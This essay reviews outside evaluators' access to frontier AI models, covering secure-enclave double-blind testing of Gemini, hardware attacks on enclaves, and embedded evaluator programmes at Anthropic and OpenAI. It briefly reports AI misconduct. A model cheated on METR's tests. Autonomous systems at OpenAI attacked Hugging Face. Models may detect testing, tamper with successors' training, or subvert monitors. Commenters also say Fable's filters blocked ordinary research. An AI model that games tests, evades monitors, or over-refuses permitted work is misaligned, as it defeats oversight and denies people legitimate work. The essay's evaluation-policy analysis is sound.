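*Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety groups should have the same access to the best models as employees of the companies that build them. It focuses mainly on using AI to speed up research. Suppose *U*(*t*) is how much the best model at time *t* accelerates research, and outsiders get each model after a delay *d*. Insiders then have an advantage of *U*(*t*)/*U*(*t* − *d*). This ratio stays constant if *U* grows exponentially, but if *U* grows faster than exponentially, the same delay gives insiders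 a larger advantage each year.

The essay illustrates this with a forecast of AI progress. In June 2028, insiders would do software research 2.8 times as fast as without AI, and outsiders with a three-month delay about twice as fast. By February 2029, insiders would be 84 times as fast and outsiders 9 times. The forecast is speculative, and its numbers, according to the essay, probably overstate the gap because outsiders will often work on problems where AI helps less. The essay's argument requires only that growth be faster than exponential, which is also uncertain.

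When the essay appeared in late June 2026, the strongest models were not for sale. The author thought companies might never widely release a stronger generation, and later put the chance at perhaps 10%. Public releases have continued since then, and Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale in November.

The essay ranks lack of fine-tuning as the least serious of five barriers, behind unreleased models, delays, safeguards and cost, on the grounds that companies will already have trained their models to do research well. One commenter objected that this applies to people who use AI for their work, while people who study AI need fine-tuning and access to the internals. The objection is right for this kind of research, since the o3 study would have been impossible with prompts alone, however early Apollo had received the model.

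Commenters also disputed the essay's claim that safeguards were not yet hindering researchers. One said that cybersecurity filters had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who does strategy research, said that Anthropic's Fable blocked ordinary work reasonably often over about five days of use. A third said that Apollo did not have access to Fable without its restrictions on AI research.

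The commenter who defended fine-tuning also gave a reason to expect wider access. As AI companies grow, they will want systems that stay safe even if an employee is a spy, so they will have to build fine-tuning interfaces that resist misuse and reveal few secrets. It will then be easier to open those interfaces to outsiders. The commenter argued that adding one outsider for every five employees with access need not raise the total risk much. This is plausible, but it depends on companies building such interfaces and then choosing to share them. OpenAI's decision to close its public fine-tuning service is a reason for doubt.

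Participants disagreed about whether evaluators should disclose what special access they have. Some thought disclosure could attract hackers, or make companies less willing to grant access because other groups would ask for the same. Others replied that companies can easily refuse such requests, and that it is harder to argue for more access when evaluators don't disclose what they lack.

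## Secure enclaves: the double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

Evaluators who test a closed model through its developer's interface have to send the developer their prompts as readable text and trust it not to train on them. A technical safeguard is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of memory and computation that even the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside organizations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. The design was meant to hide the weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google.

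### How an enclave works

Intel and AMD burn secret numbers into each processor they make with enclave support. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The H100 GPU has its own private key in its fuses, as NVIDIA explained in a 2023 post introducing the feature.

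Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates another, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. This key never leaves dedicated hardware, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops. An administrator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

The H100 does not encrypt its memory. NVIDIA considers that memory safe from "everyday physical attack tools" because it sits in the same package as the processor, and a hardware firewall blocks access from outside. Data moving between the CPU and the GPU is more exposed, so the system encrypts it. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, since an attacker could use them to infer something about the computation.

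Encryption does not stop the software inside the enclave from reading the data and sending it elsewhere. Users therefore need to know exactly what that software is. As the enclave starts, each layer, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. Systems commonly chain these fingerprints:

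*mₖ* = *H*(*mₖ₋₁* ‖ *H*(layer *k*))

Here *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings and *mₖ* is the measurement after layer *k*. Altering any layer changes its measurement and all later ones.

Attestation lets someone far away check the result. The user sends the enclave a random number, called a nonce. The enclave returns a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and a public key created at start-up, all signed with a key that traces back to the chip's secrets. The user then checks that:

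- the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate
- the nonce is the one just sent, because otherwise the operator could replay an old report from before a change to the software
- the measurements match those of the software the user expects
- the firmware is recent enough

The user sets up an encrypted connection using the public key in the report, so only that enclave can read the data the user sends. Otherwise an operator could pass on a genuine enclave's report and receive the data on a different machine.

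A matching measurement confirms the software's fingerprint but doesn't show what the software does. For that, somebody has to compile the published source code and get the same file, bit for bit, which is called a reproducible build. Not every user needs to do this, because if the operator has substituted other software, one honest person who compiles the published code and reports the mismatch publicly is enough to expose the switch.

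The code in the processor's lowest layers is secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild it and have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud operator cannot use those layers to target one customer, because every customer's hardware runs the same code.

### Two parties in one enclave

The enclave described so far protects one customer from the cloud operator, but an evaluation has two customers who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Both check the attestation report before sending their numbers.

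This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. A model's owner, however, may want to hide parts of the code that runs the model, and an evaluator may want to hide parts of the scoring code. The proposed solution is an allowlist, a list of permitted functions. A party can black out some of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden part calls only functions on the list. Adding two tensors is harmless, for example, while opening a network connection is not. The evaluator might see something like this:

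```
def next_token(prompt, weights):
    tokens = encode(prompt)
    scores = [REDACTED: calls only matmul, add, softmax]
    return choose(scores)
```

The evaluator does not learn how the layers fit together but can see that the hidden step cannot send the prompt anywhere.

PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange:

1. The owner assembles the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator assembles the prompts and scoring code.
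2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both parties request an attestation report and check it.
4. If their programs have to work together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or test set for the other to develop against. A standard text interface makes this unnecessary.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and code, with redactions if it wants them.
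6. Each party reviews the other's visible code and the allowlist check, then approves or refuses.
7. After both approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever parties they agreed on.

The mock model uses the same idea that Casper and colleagues suggested for audits in 2024. PySyft adds a technical barrier that stops code from running until both sides have approved it.

An allowlist keeps hidden code off the network, but the approved result still leaves the enclave, and dishonest scoring code could disguise some of the weights as test scores. The owner therefore also needs to limit the size of the result. Even code that uses only permitted functions could run a safer model than the one on sale, and the evaluator could not tell because it cannot inspect the weights. An owner could publish a hash of its weights and prove that its commercial service uses the same ones,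 but the procedure does not include this step.

### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined first tried the procedure across organizations in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the trial used GPT-2, a public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an H100 GPU.

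The pilot mainly tested how long two organizations need to agree on a computation. With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the computation. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants found the technical details overwhelming and asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

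Neither side had a real secret at stake, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot therefore missed its central goal of having two organizations protect confidential assets.

### The Gemini evaluation

Google DeepMind announced the evaluation with real secrets on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which compares it to an exam whose questions the student has not seen.

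The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI drew on a reserve set that no model had processed. With these prompts, AVERI tried to elicit help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, as well as hate speech and content about self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, which focused on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

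The enclave was a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100. It used Intel TDX, which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. At start-up, Google streamed in the uncompressed weights, verification keys and security settings. Google's own model server then ran Gemini and exchanged data with the other software on the machine through a local channel that did not need the network.

AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

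Trask and colleagues do not report scores, the number of prompts or how long the runs took. Their paper is evidence that several organizations could complete the procedure with a commercial model and secret tests, but it does not show how safe Gemini is. Nearly all the parties involved are represented among the paper's authors.

In both evaluations, the evaluators sent in prompts and collected answers. This is black-box access, and the paper does not mention the extras that Charnock and colleagues include even in their lowest access level. The evaluators did gain secrecy for their prompts, which is valuable because leaks are common. Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of them.

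### Where the evaluators still relied on Google

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps, and all of them concern how far an evaluator has to trust Google.

The allowlist did not cover all the code. Full coverage would have required Google to rebuild Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts, which the team judged too big a job for the project. The enclave therefore ran some proprietary code that nobody outside Google could inspect and that could have had access to AVERI's prompts. AVERI knew about this and accepted it.

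The evaluators also could not rebuild the operating system and compare fingerprints, because each build uses private signing keys and nobody without those keys can produce an identical copy. The source code is public, however, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process.

Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so evaluators relied on the model's owner to confirm that the enclave was genuine.

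Google owned both the cloud and the model under test. Trask and colleagues say that someone can break an enclave's guarantees only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, and they ask users to judge whether the two have enough reason to do so. That argument is most reassuring when the cloud provider has no stake in the evaluation. The 2024 pilot was better designed in this respect, because Microsoft owned the machines and was neither the model's owner nor the evaluator.

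The pilot still protects well against accidental leaks, such as prompts that end up in a log and later in a training set, but much less well against a developer determined to cheat. The paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong, because one party supplied the uninspected code, the operating system, the verification service and the building. Evaluators could reduce their dependence on that party by using a neutral cloud and checking the chip makers' signatures themselves. NVIDIA already lets users verify a GPU's report on their own machines.

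For Google, the arrangement involved little new risk, since the weights stayed in its own cloud.

### Attacks on enclaves

A faulty enclave can pass attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of an enclave system that Meta built to run AI on private messages. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking its measurements. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to start harmful code, and the measurements would still have matched.

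Google's enclave also received security settings at startup. Trask and colleagues do not say whether the measurements covered these settings, which an auditor would want to know.

They also speculate that attestation could help contain advanced models. If a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, they suggest, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would shut down immediately. Detecting such tampering would require measuring the software repeatedly while it runs. But the measurements they describe take place when each layer loads, so they would miss any later change.

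Attackers with physical access to a server have defeated enclaves more directly. Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 broke different guarantees:

- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, broke the secrecy of memory in SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, and the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted an attestation key from SGX. With such a key, an attacker can sign false reports that look genuine.
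- TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, obtained attestation keys that let the attackers forge reports for Intel TDX. The team showed that this also undermined the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs, because a machine with no working enclave could pass as a secure one.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside what their products are designed to prevent.

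TEE.fail matters most here because the Gemini evaluation relied on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA GPU. Trask and colleagues write that the root of trust is broken if the chip's secrets leak. A cloud company has physical access to its own servers, so it could attempt such an attack without the manufacturer's help. Nothing suggests that Google did so, and a large company would take a big risk by tampering with its own data centre to read a few test prompts. But when an evaluation uses classified material, the choice of data centre owner matters as much as the choice of chip.

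Outsiders also know less about the GPU's protections than about the processor's. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's official materials give little information about many technical details. Its researchers had to examine and instrument the software themselves to work out how the system operates and which kinds of information may remain exposed.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

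Trask and colleagues state that their system runs with less than 5% overhead, but they did not publish a measurement. They cite NVIDIA's 2023 post, where NVIDIA does not give that figure and says only that speed stays close to normal when the GPU has a lot of computing to do for each byte of input.

The account of the 2024 pilot gives the same figure but links to a different source, *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2024). Most of the team worked at Phala Network, a company that offers confidential computing. They ran three open-weight models on an H100 and an AMD processor, with protection on and off, and concluded that protection added less than 5% overhead for most typical queries.

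| Model | Loss of speed, one request at a time | Loss of capacity under full load | Extra wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 3.2% | 19% |
| Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The smallest model's overhead exceeded 5% when it handled one request at a time, and users of the two smaller models waited nearly a fifth longer for an answer to begin. Zhu and colleagues conclude that overhead approaches zero as models grow, but a simpler explanation may be that their largest model ran slowly. Protection added about 0.6 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-weight model and 0.7 for the 14-billion-weight one. The largest model, which they had compressed to fit on one GPU, produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. A delay of less than a millisecond would be negligible at that speed, but it could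 become noticeable if the same model ran faster.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) later tested the same type of Google Cloud machine as the Gemini evaluation, with an H100 and Intel TDX, and found a much larger slowdown. Under a steady stream of requests, total output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for Mistral-7B, a loss of 15.0%, and from 994 to 820 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a loss of 17.5%. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed. The wait for the first token grew by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

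In this test the larger model slowed down more, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it may do less computing per token than Mistral-7B, and a fixed delay would then take up a larger share of the time. Wang and colleagues did not identify the cause. They also left Secure Boot off, so they measured the speed of this configuration but did not establish that it was secure.

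Loading a model is slower still. In 2023, NVIDIA put the speed of the encrypted link between CPU and GPU at about 4 gigabytes per second. Filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory at that rate takes 20 seconds. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine that kept swapping models in and out, and found that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection.

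Newer hardware and software have reduced the slowdown from confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that changes to software and configuration remove most of it on Blackwell, the generation after the H100. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead in steady use for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on Blackwell Ultra.

The 5% figure is therefore too low for the kind of machine the pilot used, but this hardly affects the case for enclaves in safety testing. An evaluator loads one model once and runs a fixed set of prompts, so a 20% increase in running time would turn a ten-hour run into a twelve-hour run. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The 2024 pilot is consistent with this, since the machines accounted for only 4% of its 28 minutes.

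### Beyond prompts and answers

An enclave could in principle allow much deeper access than the Gemini evaluation did. The evaluator's code runs next to the model, so it could read activations, apply a probe and, as with OrigaMI, release only the score.

To allow this, Google's model server would need a way to pass activations to the evaluator's program, and Google would have to approve each use. This could still reveal some details of the architecture, since even the length of an activation shows how wide a layer is. The team behind the 2024 pilot suggested combining PySyft with NNsight, so that researchers could propose experiments without learning architectural details the owner wants to hide.

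Gradients would require more changes. The owner would have to supply software that can also run the backward pass, and the GPU would need extra memory to store activations for it, which could be a problem on a single H100. With gradients, an evaluator could submit an entire search for harmful prompts as one program. Once both sides approved it, the program could run for hundreds of steps without contacting anything outside the enclave. Fine-tuning could work similarly, with the enclave deleting the altered weights when it shuts down.

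The largest models do not fit on one GPU. At one byte each, 2.8 trillion weights would alone fill 35 H100s. Every machine in such a cluster would have to pass attestation, and the system would have to protect the data travelling between them. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the fast links between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a later system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that joins 72 GPUs into one protected unit. Trask and colleagues name evaluations on many connected machines as their next milestone.

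Encrypting the links would not hide when the GPUs communicate. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages within a cluster could reveal proprietary information about a model and called for research on this before anyone scales the method up.

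## Evaluators working inside the developer

Developers can also give outsiders deep access by treating them somewhat like employees. An embedded evaluator works for another organization but uses the developer's computers and internal tools, often in the developer's offices. The developer protects its secrets through screening, contracts and a review of whatever the evaluator publishes, whereas in the Gemini pilot, Google and the evaluators relied on encryption to keep their secrets from each other.

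Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements for evaluators to work inside the company in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's are narrower than Anthropic's, and critics say they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. But the first large assessment to come out of Anthropic left out most of its best evidence.

### What an embedded evaluator gets

The developer first approves each evaluator individually. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest concerns. Approved evaluators work on company devices, and their accounts determine which models, documents and colleagues they can reach. The developer can log what they do and end the arrangement by closing the accounts. Before an evaluator publishes a report, the developer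 checks it for confidential information.

NDIF and vLLM-Lens give researchers access to a model, but not to the records and people behind it. An embedded evaluator who notices something odd in a transcript can ask for the checkpoint that produced it, look through the training data and question the engineer who ran the training. The material that leaves the building is mostly a written report, which the developer's staff can read line by line, whereas they could not judge two gigabytes of activations that way.

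Evaluators also remember what they saw after they leave. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from moving straight to a competitor. Evaluators have their own rules too. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename (METR, 2026).

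### Why testing the finished model was not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A finished model may also detect that it is being tested.

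The argument became more urgent in 2026, when autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research says the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it.

METR had already tried short stays inside both companies. One of its employees spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and published the results in March 2026. Another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. METR's report on the OpenAI test, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), also notes that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap that outsiders could not have found by sending prompts to a model. OpenAI has since started monitoring those runs.

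For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used AI. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories make a weaker pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

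### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees company equipment and office space. They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems about as freely as its own risk assessment team can, according to a Japanese-language report by Akinai (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

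According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access and tokens. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic justifies the programme by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to examine the secret material and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. Readers will therefore sometimes have to accept a conclusion without seeing the material it is based on.

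### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that evaluators receive what each assessment needs, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. Its protocols refer to "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security for the time a company gets to fix a flaw before others hear about it.

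METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample from the run's checkpoints, read transcripts from training and evaluation, and examine the monitoring records. Within those limits, METR chooses its own priorities and can run elicitation experiments. The second assessment would be another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

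Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its staff will have six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs, and can try some of their own tools and tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

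Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, even if they are alarming. This works against the reason for embedding evaluators, since outsiders cannot otherwise test these models. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those on internal-only models, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. This access may come close to AL3, the deepest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

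| Evaluator and host | People and time | What they can examine | Work on internals or training | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems | Acceleration study used company data and interviews | No veto; Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Unreleased models, training data, monitoring records | Own tests on training checkpoints | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
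| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Largest reinforcement learning run | Elicitation experiments on checkpoints | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, internal evaluations | Own tools and tests on those models | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Training runs | Analysis of model internals | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI |

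### Apollo's four-month pilot

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, the longest of the OpenAI assignments with a stated length. The team will investigate subversion, in which a model secretly works against the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. The project builds on Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, including the experiment on o3's training checkpoints.

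The team will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is of little use without the fourth. Suppose a model attempted subversion five times, and each attempt had an independent chance *d* of being noticed. The probability that OpenAI's records would show none of the attempts is (1 − *d*)⁵. If *d* is 50%, that probability is 3%, and a clean record would be good evidence that the model had not tried. If *d* is 5%, the probability is 77%, and a clean record would be very weak evidence. An evaluator may be able to estimate *d* by testing the monitors, but not from the records alone.

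For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of changes made during training, and a list of behaviours its monitors flagged. Apollo will also get tools and computing power for its own tests. Those tests could include fine-tuning of the kind used on o3, but OpenAI does not mention new training runs among the things it will provide.

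Apollo will publish one report on training and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement.

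A stricter rule applies to what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor did not work for a month, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, for example in the monitor's logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and how this limits the assessment, but not what the engineer said, so readers would be unable to tell whether the missing information matters.

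### What METR learned about Anthropic's pace

Inside access allowed METR to study how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the project inside Anthropic. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

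The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

acceleration = (points per month since October 2025) / (points per month before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the last 12 months brought as much progress as 23 months would have before. Other reasonable analyses gave values between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

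METR concluded from this and everything else it had seen that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair headline, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks.

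The private material mattered most when METR checked Anthropic's public claims. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the version METR was allowed to read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

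The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers were unlikely to guess how close the number was to the limit, or that Anthropic thought the limit might already have been exceeded. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not prove that METR caused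 the announcement.

### What readers could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material. It lists the important evidence in a table that separates what it could discuss from what it could not.

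That table helps readers see where evidence is missing, but they can't recover the evidence from it. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both quite unsure how to put it together. Redaction does more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because two competent people could interpret it differently and readers who can't see it can't judge between their interpretations.

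On the public evidence alone, the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. METR's estimate of about 2 is a judgement by people who saw more of the evidence, so its credibility depends largely on how much one trusts METR. Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts is serious, because if the evidence explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it could speed up the race that the assessment was meant to warn about. But the same reason would apply to almost any detailed evidence on this subject, so future assessments of acceleration will probably have the same gap in their public evidence.

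METR's work began two months before Anthropic announced the six-person arrangement, so that arrangement may not give Anthropic the same right to remove "any non-public information". Readers should be able to tell from METR's tables whether Anthropic keeps redactions narrow in future reports.

Critics doubted METR's suitability from the start. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) argues that METR has too few people and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The November reports weaken the objection about ties a little, because METR publicly criticised its host's wording. The objection about authority still holds because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas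 a bank supervisor acts under a law that the bank cannot cancel.

### The case for embedding on security grounds

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, that embedding evaluators inside a developer can give them more access while also protecting secrets better. In their view, many risks depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally. Evaluators with employee-like access can study those practices more deeply and flexibly than they could through an outside interface, and can do so under stronger security controls.

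When a developer sends documents to an evaluator or gives them access through an interface, the evaluator's computers become a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator who works on the developer's machines has less to lose in such an attack, because the documents and models stay behind the developer's defences.

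Embedding, however, exposes evaluators to many more secrets. Casper and colleagues observe that a company's own employees may leak more than outside researchers, but this is less reassuring when outsiders have more of the access that employees have. OpenAI's list of pre-approved contacts is one way to limit this exposure, but it also makes the assessment worse.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that developers start hosting evaluators now to assess, at a minimum, the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. They want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to continuous assessment. Transluce's assessment is far from continuous, at six weeks, although OpenAI and Transluce intend a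 broader one in early 2027. Transluce does have a clear route for raising concerns. It can take them from its contact person to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee.

### Access, evidence and OpenAI's pledge

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that such access produces useful results. In METR's earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR had unusual access, but the model's cheating made the scores unreliable. In the acceleration study, METR had the company's private data and still ended with a range from 1.3 to 3. In both cases, the remaining uncertainty was about how to interpret the evidence METR was allowed to see.

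Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Work by embedded evaluators is hard to repeat. Only people Anthropic admits can repeat METR's interviews and calculations, whereas any laboratory with the hardware can rerun an NDIF experiment on the same public weights. A second, independent team of evaluators at the same company would help.

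Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design for embedded evaluations based on four claims. This is a sensible way to turn access into evidence, because it commits evaluators in advance to questions whose answers could be embarrassing. The paper warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

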